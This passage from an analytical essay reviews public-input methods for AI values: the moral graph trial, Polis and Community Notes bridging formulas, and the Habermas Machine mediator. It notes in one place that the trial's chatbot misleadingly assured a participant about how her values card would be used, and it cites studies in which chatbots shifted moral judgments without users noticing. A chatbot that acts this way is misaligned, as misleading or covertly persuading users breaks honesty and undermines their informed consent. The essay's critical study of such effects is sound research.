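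They also argue that preference-based models treat the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste. A moral graph could at least record it as progress, along with a reason. But participants in a society that accepted slavery might have drawn the arrow the other way, and the format has no means of correcting that.

The comparison with grammar has limits too. A grammar lets people say almost anything, but a values card records what to attend to, so it has no place for a claim about what abortion is, such as that it is murder. That claim may have been the main point for the participant who began with it. The researchers could reply that a chatbot can talk to the girl well without settling whether abortion is murder.

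A language model also has to interpret the text of the values cards. In a forum discussion of the method, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one reader argues that its success comes less from the format of the values than from the model that turns them into replies, because that model learned from ordinary human writing and pursues the values only mildly. On this view, the format mainly determines how much people spell out and how much they leave to the model's common sense. Two models could therefore follow the same graph and still give the girl different advice.

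## What the moral graph trial showed

The moral graph trial tested whether ordinary people could build a graph and would accept the result, but it didn't test a model that follows one. In 2023, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and matched them to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts, on abortion, parenting or the weapons of the January 6 rioters. The median participant took 15 minutes. Together, the participants produced a graph with 85 values and 100 arrows, including one small cycle.

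Some of the arrows could guide a chatbot's reply to the Christian girl. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants agreed that it is wiser to help someone engage with her confusion about a choice than to help her follow her intuition. They also thought it wiser to help a user find a human mentor or explore her options than to list different viewpoints, and wiser still to help her think critically about each perspective. The devout participant's card, "Religious Adherence", lost to one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

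All of this is sensible, and a good counsellor might have suggested it without a survey. The case for the moral graph is that people with different politics arrived at the result and mostly accepted it. The institute found cases where a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third value wiser than either. But such pairs could turn up even if the two parties mostly disagreed.

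### How satisfied participants were

| Outcome | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Reached a values card | 97% |
| Felt that a merged card represented them well | 95% |
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their value's position in the graph was fair | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Found that the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

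These are high figures for a process that dealt with abortion and the January 6 riot. Republicans endorsed their values and trusted the process even more than Democrats did, while Democrats gained more respect for other participants. Trust from both parties is encouraging, because a method that only one party trusted would be of little use to a developer.

Klingefjord and colleagues also had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first answer was. Participants whose first answers were more ideological felt no worse represented than the others. The researchers treat this as evidence that the graph is robust, meaning that a resourceful outsider would find it hard to influence. But nobody in the trial tried to influence it. Almost nine in ten participants were also satisfied, so a link between ideology and dissatisfaction would have been hard to detect.

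The 89% figure for fairness is hard to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who said their value had ended up in a fair position, after seeing it beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. Someone can accept their value's position as fair without agreeing that the value ranked above it is wiser. The difference matters because the researchers also cite participants' endorsement of wiser values as a sign that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI more capable than themselves.

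Even sincere satisfaction is weak evidence that the values are good, since people can be pleased with a process that misled them. If the devout participant reported feeling well represented, she did so after the chatbot had misleadingly assured her that her card wouldn't guide conversations with all users.

People may also fail to notice when a chatbot has influenced them. The 53 participants in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* rated a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as about equally likeable and convincing, but only the persuasive one changed their moral judgments. Their average rating of acts they had considered quite wrong fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report that this drift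 does not explain the change. A survey asking people whether they feel well represented would probably not detect an effect like this.

The Meaning Alignment Institute admits that participants judged only the process, because none of them had used a model trained on the graph. It expects satisfaction to fall once graphs have consequences that some people dislike. Klingefjord and colleagues add that they never asked whether participants thought the right people had been consulted, although their definition of input legitimacy includes this.

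### The comparison with Polis

For comparison with these ratings, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two more studies on Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Each had 300 participants who were similarly representative of the United States. The first repeated the exercise that Huang and colleagues had used to write a constitution, starting from 25 of the same statements and asking people to help pick rules for a chatbot. The second was about how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl, and started from 25 first replies that participants in the moral graph trial had typed to the chatbot.

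The moral graph scored higher on every relevant survey question. The samples were alike, so differences between participants probably don't explain the gap. But the two processes differed in almost every other way. One group answered a chatbot's questions about their lives, received a card written for them, and read stories, while the other mostly voted on strangers' sentences. Participants may have rated the moral graph higher simply because they liked the personal attention.

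Testing whether the graph itself made participants more satisfied would have required a third group that had the interview and received a card but never saw a story or an arrow. If that group had been just as satisfied, the graph would have added nothing to satisfaction. The question about a value's position in the graph has no counterpart on Polis, so the 89% figure can't be compared with anything.

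The second study also put Polis at a disadvantage, because its participants started with people's first replies, the kind of material the interview is meant to improve. The result may therefore show that people prefer refined statements to raw opinion, however the statements are processed afterwards. Having people vote on the finished values cards in Polis would have been a fairer comparison between the graph and bridging.

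### "Informed Autonomy"

People often complain that majority voting drowns out the few who know the subject well. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the moral graph often brings "expert" values to the top without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. For the abortion prompt, they counted women who had considered an abortion as experts.

The researchers used a language model to search the transcripts for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and it found 60 conversations. The search didn't check the participant's sex, so it might have included a man who had considered an abortion with his partner. Those conversations produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22% of them, or about 13 conversations. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank ranking. When they ranked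 values by direct votes instead, it slipped slightly.

Supporters of the method would hope for this result, but one value in one trial is too little evidence for the word "often". The other 19 values came from more than three-quarters of the experts' conversations. If most of those values fell as "Informed Autonomy" rose, the graph did not favour expertise in general.

It also matters how many people without such experience produced the same card. If it was equally common among them, the graph may have promoted a widely shared idea that experts also held. The drop in direct votes counts somewhat against this explanation, since a merely popular value should have done well there. But PageRank scores can change a lot when a graph has few arrows, so the card's rise might partly reflect the order in which people took part. The researchers could check this by shuffling the order many times and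 recalculating the ranking.

The experts may not have agreed with one another, either. The devout participant might well have been among the 60 the search identified, because she had a pregnancy scare in college, but other participants judged a different value wiser than hers. People who have faced the decision know things that others don't, but they can still draw opposite lessons from it. When they do, the choice between their values depends on everyone else's judgments.

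### Values from other prompts

Users will ask a chatbot about far more than the three subjects in the trial, so Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the values apply beyond the prompt that produced them. They showed each participant a mix of values from the chosen prompt and the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply to the chosen one. Participants selected values from the chosen prompt 38.2% of the time and values from the other prompts 38.3% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the values generalize.

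Participants who chose almost at random, or who approved of anything that sounded kind, would produce the same result. The way the software chose the values makes these explanations harder to rule out. It started with 12 popular values and 12 recent ones, then showed the six most similar to the participant's own card, so values that clearly didn't fit were unlikely to appear. Someone who had talked about abortion would see a value from the weapons prompt only if it resembled what she had already said. Deliberately including a few values that didn't fit would have shown whether participants could tell the difference.

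If the result is right, it also seems to conflict with the researchers' argument that values depend heavily on context, one of their main reasons for rejecting averages. A value that suits a question about weapons and one about abortion equally well doesn't seem to depend much on context. They could reply that the relevant contexts are narrower than a prompt. For example, advising someone in distress could come up in a conversation about abortion or about parenting. That is plausible, but the test covered only whole prompts.

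Klingefjord and colleagues also offer a sample conversation on a new subject. One of them played a parent whose child refused to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 looked up suitable values from the graph before each reply. For comparison, they had Claude 2.1 choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. The principles it chose were vaguer, and one was mainly about not sounding like a medical authority. The example shows that a model can use values from the graph, but it can't show that they lead to better advice, because the two conversations used different models and nobody outside the project judged the replies.

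### The votes behind each arrow

Each participant judged three stories, so the trial collected about 1,500 judgments at most. That is an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows, or fewer if some judgments went to arrows that failed. If only 40% of Americans would agree that a particular change was a gain in wisdom, at least eight people in a random sample of 15 would still agree about one time in five. The graph would then gain an arrow that most Americans don't agree with. A single arrow can decide which value wins under PageRank, so errors like this could change what a model does.

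The stricter rule that the Meaning Alignment Institute described in October 2023 would prevent some of these errors. But at most 69 of the 71 candidate arrows passed it, so the 100 arrows in the later paper may include some with fewer votes or weaker agreement than that rule required.

Having few votes on each arrow especially disadvantages minorities. A religious group that makes up 5% of the population would average less than one voter per arrow, so other people would decide whether its values are wiser than the alternatives. Klingefjord and colleagues would say that asking who became wiser brings out better judgment than a majority vote on what a chatbot should do. They may be right, but participants in the trial didn't answer both questions about the same values.

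Another difficulty is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to favour the change, and the researchers report no test with the stories reversed. Participants could answer that the character had not become wiser, so agreement wasn't automatic. Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories by comparing them to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before judging. However, the briefing for a deliberative poll includes arguments for and against each proposal, while each of these stories includes only the case for the change.

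Arguments written by a language model can have a large effect on people's moral judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older participants judged two well-known dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, then read a model's counterargument. About 32% reversed their judgment in one dilemma and 37% in the other. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, because people don't always answer such dilemmas the same way twice. A story is also gentler than a direct counterargument. But if stories persuaded a third of the people who would otherwise disagree, support for a change that 35% of participants thought wise would rise to 57%.

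The institute hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add arrows to a moral graph for people to check. It says this would work only if an AI can't write moral reasoning that sounds good for arbitrary changes in values. Reversed stories would test that condition. If one group approved of a change and another group approved of its opposite, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's writing skill.

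### Work since the trial

The researchers planned a second, larger trial that could settle many of these doubts. In October 2023 the institute wanted to use 100 prompts instead of three and recruit participants from around the world. It expected to spend $50,000 on participants and computing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that agreement among Americans might not carry over to countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. They also said they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph.

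Nobody seems to have built a larger graph from human participants since the trial. None of the posts that the Meaning Alignment Institute lists up to February 2026 announces one, and no independent group appears to have replicated the trial. Edelman and colleagues still used the 2023 trial as their example in December 2025, and listed "few existing implementations" among the problems with thick models of value. Detailed criticism is also scarce. In a forum discussion of the 2024 paper, one reader usefully asked whether the researchers had varied the process to see how the results changed.

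The institute's later projects relied less on the public. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* describes a large "synthetic" moral graph as work in progress and mentions an unfunded proposal to build a graph for the debate over housing in San Francisco. Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. It warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved much on existing methods. The grant's final report says only that the money came from other sources.

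The Meaning Alignment Institute released the model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. It is a small version of Meta's Llama, fine-tuned to mark which parts of its answers reflect which values. A language model produced the training material by reading users' questions, working out what would be worth attending to in each situation and writing a reply. No members of the public supplied those values or judged which were wiser. The institute asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate the model's answers. They found the answers more interesting and novel, but the institute called the findings inconclusive. At best, the findings are evidence that values cards are a useful format for training. They don't test whether the public's graph contains the right values.

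By February 2026 the institute was writing about documents that the companies' own staff had written. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* argues that Anthropic's constitution, which describes a character for Claude, was a better approach than the long list of rules in OpenAI's Model Spec at the time. The paper discusses how a developer should write values down, but not how the public could supply them, which is the question the 2023 trial was meant to answer.

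## Selecting statements that opposing groups both endorse

Bridging requires much less of people than the moral graph does. They only vote on short statements, and a formula selects the ones with the widest approval across groups that usually disagree. Two well-known systems that work this way are Polis, which governments use for public consultations, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). Both can also supply training material for language models, as Polis did for Huang and colleagues.

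*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal of bridging as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. Trust is difficult to measure, so most systems use a proxy called diverse approval, which means that people who would normally disagree approve of the same item. However, two groups can approve of the same statement and still distrust each other.

### How Polis forms opinion groups

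The convener of a Polis conversation writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone. Because this takes only a few minutes, Polis can include far more people than a jury. The largest conversation analysed in *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) had more than 33,000 participants.

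The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. With 128 statements, each participant is a point in 128 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the two directions in which participants differ most. These become the axes of a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together.

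Another algorithm, k-means clustering, then divides the map into groups. It places centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries between two and five groups and selects the number that fits best. It doesn't use information about anyone's party or church, so the groups reflect only how people voted in that conversation.

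### Group-aware consensus

Polis scores each statement by estimating how likely a member of each group is to agree with it, then multiplying these probabilities. The result is the group-aware consensus:

score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability for the last of k groups. Plain percentages are unreliable when few people have voted, so Dong and colleagues estimate each probability as (agree + 1) / (agree + disagree + 2) in their own analysis of Polis data. If all three voters in a group agree with a statement, the estimate is 80% instead of 100%.

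Suppose 1,000 people discuss how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and the software sorts them into a mostly secular group of 900 and a devout group of 100. Statement X is that the chatbot should leave religion out of its answer. Statement Y is that it should help her find someone who has faced the same decision.

| Statement | Agreement in group of 900 | Agreement in group of 100 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
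|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

A majority vote selects X and bridging selects Y. Choosing Y means 130 fewer people get a statement they agree with, but it avoids a rule that only a fifth of the devout group accept. The formula does this by giving both groups equal weight whatever their size. On statement Y, one vote from the devout group changes the score nine times as much as one from the secular group.

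The product also falls as the number of groups rises. If 70% of every group agrees, the score is 0.49 with two groups, 0.34 with three and 0.17 with five. A score of 0.3 could therefore mean broad agreement in one conversation and sharp division in another.

Extra groups can even reverse a ranking. Suppose statement V has 90% agreement in one group and 50% in another, while W has 65% and 75%. W scores higher, 0.49 to 0.45. If the software splits the first group into two halves with the same agreement rates, no votes change, but V now scores higher, 0.41 to 0.32.

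A statement can rank high on bridging without having much support. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve with one that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve. The second ranks higher on bridging, although most people in each party don't approve of it. A convener can avoid this by also requiring a minimum level of agreement in each group.

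### Max-min agreement

A simpler rule ranks each statement by its agreement in the group that likes it least. Under this max-min rule, X scores 0.20 and Y scores 0.70. Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the scores. High agreement in one group can't make up for low agreement in another, as it can under group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' agreement rates. For example, a statement with 95% and 55% agreement would beat Y under group-aware consensus, by 0.52 to 0.49, but lose under max-min.

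In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used the rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They had developed an earlier version for an OpenAI program on public input to AI. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three sides. They thought that using only two sides might marginalize Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either.

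Each side first held its own online dialogue, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one. Participants answered open questions and voted on some of each other's answers, and software predicted how they would have voted on the rest. The organizers picked bridging statements, had a language model condense them, and asked reviewers from both sides to check the wording. Everyone then voted on the final statements, so the published figures don't depend on predicted votes.

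All five demands to world leaders received at least 90% agreement on every side, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five messages to residents of the region received at least 84%. A call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements received the lowest agreement.

That people could agree on this at such a time is remarkable, but it isn't strong evidence for the max-min rule. The participants were all peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and Konya and colleagues had no comparison group. An ordinary majority vote would also have approved all ten statements, since each had overwhelming support on both sides. The rule may have mattered more in choosing which statements to condense, though nobody checked which ones a simple vote count would have chosen.

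Max-min works less well with many groups. If a convener divides people by age, sex and religion as well as nationality, one wrong prediction about one subgroup can eliminate a good statement. Konya and colleagues therefore also accepted statements that did well under the Community Notes model, which doesn't need groups.

### The Community Notes model

On X, volunteers write notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that each rater u gives to each note n:

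predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, captures how lenient the rater is. The last term captures viewpoint by multiplying f_u and f_n, the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale. It raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and the algorithm ranks notes by it.

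The software learns every position and intercept from the ratings alone. It looks for values that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ [(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)]

The first part is the prediction error, and the rest is a penalty for large values. Since the penalty on intercepts is five times higher, the model fits ratings using viewpoint where possible. A note that only one side likes gets a position near that side. A note gets a high intercept only if raters with varied positions approve of it. In the original version, X published a note if its intercept reached 0.40.

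Statements X and Y show how this rule resembles the others. In a simplified version that ignores the penalties, μ and leniency, the secular group is at +1 on the scale, the devout group is at −1, and agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0. The model fits X with an intercept of 0.55 and a position of 0.35, because 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 and 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. It fits Y with an intercept of 0.70 and a position of 0. Y has the higher intercept, so it wins again. The sizes of the groups don't matter here, but they can in the real system, which has to estimate everyone's position and applies the penalties.

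Wojcik and colleagues see it as an advantage that the model has no clusters, because nobody has to decide how many groups there are. After a first run, their algorithm also removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of the raters. Such filtering is a reasonable defence against trolls when the question is whether a note is helpful, but in a moral consultation it could remove sincere dissenters.

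### Evidence from Community Notes

Before launching the algorithm widely, Twitter compared it with a supermajority rule, which required at least 84% of a note's raters to find it helpful. In a survey of 7,387 users in December 2021, Republicans found notes chosen by bridging algorithms about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points more. People who saw the bridging notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, while those who saw notes chosen by supermajority were 22% less likely.

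Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. In a second survey, with 15,935 users, the reduction was still substantial, at 26%, and was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

The system has since grown much larger. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that a note's chance of being published depends heavily on its topic. X published 10.9% of notes overall, but 27.2% of those about scams and fraud, 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. These figures are approximate because they assigned topics using mostly English keywords, which left 79% of notes unclassified.

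Andreou and Sirivianos say the gap exists because both sides recognize fraud as harmful but disagree about what is misleading in politics. Some of the political notes probably deserved to fail, since 71% of all notes fell on their author's side of the political scale. Still, the gap should concern a convener who hopes to use bridging for moral questions, which are much more like elections than fraud. Abortion wasn't among the topics, but notes about it probably wouldn't bridge easily.

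People also disagree along more than one dimension. When Andreou and Sirivianos placed raters and notes on a second scale, the error in predicting unseen ratings fell by 6%. A third scale reduced it by only another 0.3%. The first scale seems to run from political left to right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, based on the topics at its extremes, but they did not measure trust directly.

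Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7% of those with the most. Adding a second scale to the model would not get the unpublished notes published under the present rule, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model. A designer could require agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient.

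The same choice would arise with the girl's question. Two Democrats may disagree about it because one is devout and the other isn't, and a devout Democrat may side with a devout Republican. A single scale has to combine religion and politics, so the model might not count an agreement between believers and non-believers as bridging a divide.

Bridging also needs enough raters on each side. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, below the overall rate, but these notes typically had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek figure was 11.7%. The shortage of raters, rather than the formula, put Greek speakers at a disadvantage.

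### How platform, convener and participant shape Polis results

Gelauff examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants and found that the number of opinion groups depends partly on how the software works. Reports on Polis conversations often lead with this number and present it as a finding about the public.

Polis redraws its map as votes arrive, each time starting from the previous result, so the final groups depend on the order of events as well as the votes. The exported data don't include the intermediate steps, and Gelauff couldn't reproduce the reported groups from the exports. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. He found more groups in 33 of the others and fewer in nine.

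Gelauff doesn't claim that his group counts are more correct. But group-aware consensus multiplies agreement across groups, so changing the number of groups can change which statements win, as with V and W. The software also has to choose at least two groups, so it divides even a crowd that broadly agrees.

The platform also affects which statements people see. Its formula gives priority to statements that are new, separate the groups or attract agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone has accepted gets 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone has rejected. Gelauff found that a bug had made all statements equally likely to be shown between March 2025 and July 2026.

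Conveners wrote a median of 23 opening statements and decided which of the participants' statements to admit. In about half of the conversations with a known moderation policy, a moderator had to approve each new statement before anyone else saw it. Moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, though the rate was lower in a typical conversation, and Polis doesn't notify participants whether their statements were accepted. If moderators rejected every statement that mentioned prayer, a reader of the final report on the girl's question might conclude that nobody had thought of it.

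Most participants came once and stayed for about four minutes. Where moderators admitted few statements, the median participant voted on 93% of those available. In more open conversations, the median participant voted on only 15%, so the software had to build its map from a mostly empty table of votes.

Gelauff advises conveners to analyse the votes again after a conversation closes. This is sensible, but a convener who tries several methods can pick the result it prefers. Announcing the method in advance and publishing the votes would reduce that risk.

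### A randomized comparison

Few experiments have compared Polis with another way of summarizing the same opinions. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomized trial in which Venkat showed summaries from three methods to a nationally representative sample. One method was Polis, one was an algorithm that draws on social choice theory, and one was an algorithm that analyses how arguments support or attack each other. Participants felt better represented by the social choice summary than by the Polis one.

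Random assignment makes this better evidence about how people feel than the comparison between Polis and the moral graph, where the whole experience differed. One possible explanation is that common ground leaves out what matters most to each group. A devout participant might accept statement Y and still feel that a summary that doesn't mention faith doesn't represent her. If so, a developer looking for rules that most people can accept might still prefer bridging, but a developer who wants a faithful picture of public opinion should not prefer it.

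### Whether bridging rewards vagueness

Critics suspect that opposing groups agree mainly on statements with little content. In Snohomish County, the one unanimous recommendation was to use AI only where it is the best solution. Konya and colleagues also warn that bridging may naturally favor bland statements. A vague statement could also hide a disagreement. For example, everyone might agree that a chatbot should respect the girl's values but disagree about whether it should mention her church.

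Dong and colleagues tested this by measuring ambiguity as disagreement over how a statement applies to particular cases. For each statement, they asked a set of raters whether it permits a given case and whether it prohibits it. They combined the two answers into a single judgment between 0 and 1. If x is the average judgment across raters, then

disagreement on a case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

This value is 0 if all raters give the same clear verdict, 0.36 if they split 90 to 10, and 1 if they split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is the average of this value over all the cases.

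One language model wrote the cases and 30 descriptions of people with a stake in the subject, and another simulated the raters by judging each case from each person's point of view. Dong and colleagues applied this method to four Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate. They measured bridging by the max-min rule, using the two opinion groups that Polis had found in each conversation.

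None of the four conversations showed a stable link between ambiguity and higher bridging scores, which we would expect if vagueness helped statements bridge. In the energy conversation, ambiguous statements did somewhat worse. Dong and colleagues suggest that people may want to know what a proposal would mean in practice before they accept it. They also found that, among machine-written group statements from another experiment, greater ambiguity went with less strong agreement and hardly any change in opposition.

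This is the best test of the charge so far, but it has weaknesses. Dong and colleagues compared simulated and human raters on only one subject, university speech policies, and found a moderate correlation of 0.48 between their rankings. They had no human ratings for the Polis statements, which they had machine-translated. Noise in the measure would make a real relationship harder to detect. The test also covered 63 to 133 statements per conversation, while a convener typically uses only the few ranked highest, where the pattern could be different.

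A statement can also be clear but trivial. A rule that a chatbot must not insult the girl would be easy to apply, so its ambiguity would be low, but it would hardly help a developer write an answer. Dong and colleagues' results count against the idea that bridging rewards ambiguity, but bridging may still favour safe subjects. The success of fraud notes on X fits that possibility quite well. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly worry that bridging on social media might promote cat videos.

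### Small groups and shared errors

Bridging can protect a minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a separate group. Suppose the software divides 1,000 people evenly into left and right, and 25 members of each group are Muslim. One statement is that the chatbot should suggest a pastor to any religious girl who asks about abortion. All the Muslim participants disagree because some of these girls would want an imam. Everyone else agrees, so agreement is 95% in both groups and the group-aware consensus is 0.90.

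If the software had put the 50 Muslim participants in their own group, the same votes would have given a score close to zero. But they form a group only if they vote differently from everyone else on enough statements to stand out on a two-dimensional map. People who usually vote with the left or the right but differ on a few matters vital to them will probably be placed in the larger groups.

Conveners can avoid this by naming the groups in advance, as Konya and colleagues did, but then the conveners decide which minorities count. They can instead require that the chosen set of statements represent people in proportion to their numbers. Revel and Pénigaud describe one such requirement, justified representation. If a convener selects ten statements, and a tenth of the participants all approve of the same candidate statement, at least one of those participants must approve of something in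 the final set. The rule doesn't require clusters, but it guarantees little. It would not cover the 50 Muslim participants unless the set had at least 20 statements.

Even a minority with its own group gets only something like a veto. It can stop a rule it finds intolerable, but it can't use the score to correct an injustice that the majority doesn't yet recognize. If all of a devout group and 10% of a secular one support a statement, the statement scores 0.10, however good the reasons for it are.

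Groups that oppose each other can also share a mistake. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice that people on the left and right both hold against a disadvantaged minority. A statement expressing it would bridge the political divide very well. They suggest that bridging may need further constraints, but whoever chose them would be exercising the kind of authority that bridging was supposed to make unnecessary.

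Wojcik and colleagues could check whether popular notes were also informative by testing whether readers became less likely to believe misleading claims. A moral consultation has no comparable test, because the participants disagree about the right answer. Agreement between opponents is some evidence that a statement isn't merely partisan, but much weaker evidence that it is right, especially if few or none of the people it would harm took part.

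Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the results of such systems should guide the public's thinking, not bind it. X can follow this advice fairly easily, since it can leave a post without a note when raters disagree. But a chatbot has to tell the girl something, so if no useful statement bridges the groups, the developer still has to decide what the model will say.

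## AI mediators and AI representatives

If none of the participants' statements has support across the groups, a language model can act as an AI mediator, writing new statements and leaving the final choice to the participants. Some designs give the model a larger role. An AI facilitator joins the discussion, and an AI representative interviews a person and then deliberates in their place.

### The Habermas Machine

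The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. One version writes statements, and the other predicts how much each participant would agree with them. Participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to each other. The procedure has seven steps:

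1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. The first model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. It is a Bradley-Terry model that scores statements for one person at a time.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that majorities prefer to each of the others wins, and a further rule settles cases where there is no such candidate.
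5. After several runs of steps 2 to 4, participants rank the four winners themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Participants write private critiques of that statement. The machine uses these to write revised statements, which participants rank again.
7. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose three secular and two devout participants discuss how a chatbot should answer the Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The first winning statement might be that the chatbot should help her weigh her options without taking sides. The devout participants object that this ignores her faith. In the revised statement, the chatbot should also ask whether she wants to talk about her faith.

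This design mainly delegates the wording to the model, but also some judgment. In the first round, the model's predictions eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts before any participant sees them. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues say this simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, who would then in effect have a weaker vote. One remedy they suggest is to show people the predictions and let them correct mistakes.

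### Trials of the Habermas Machine

In 2023, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom helped to train or test the AI mediator. In one trial, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so an experienced mediator might have done better. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

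People chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a revision just because they have put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people rank statements that the machine wrote with and without their critiques. This group ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Participants' opinions also converged. Within groups, the gap between the shares on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The gap didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the convergence. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won. The cause may therefore be mediation in general rather than AI mediation in particular.

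The evidence on minorities is mixed. Measured by textual similarity, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it, so the process as a whole still tended to shrink minorities.

No independent group seems to have replicated these trials. Most of the recent criticism concerns the system's aim rather than its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured towards consensus. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include an agreed account of what the group disagrees about. Such an account would be useful to a parliament, but less useful to a developer who needs one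 policy for the girl's question.

Some people may also refuse to take part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what an AI mediator writes, and might have changed their minds if they had. But if sceptics stay away, even a mediator that treats every participant fairly will produce a statement without the sceptics' input.

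### A veto in proportion to numbers

Under the Schulze method, a minority's preferences can have no effect on the result. If three of five participants rank the same statement first, it wins however much the other two dislike it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insulting statement wins when a slight majority prefers it. Minorities in the British trials received extra weight on average, which doesn't protect any particular group.

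Chooi and colleagues instead want the winner to come from the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than

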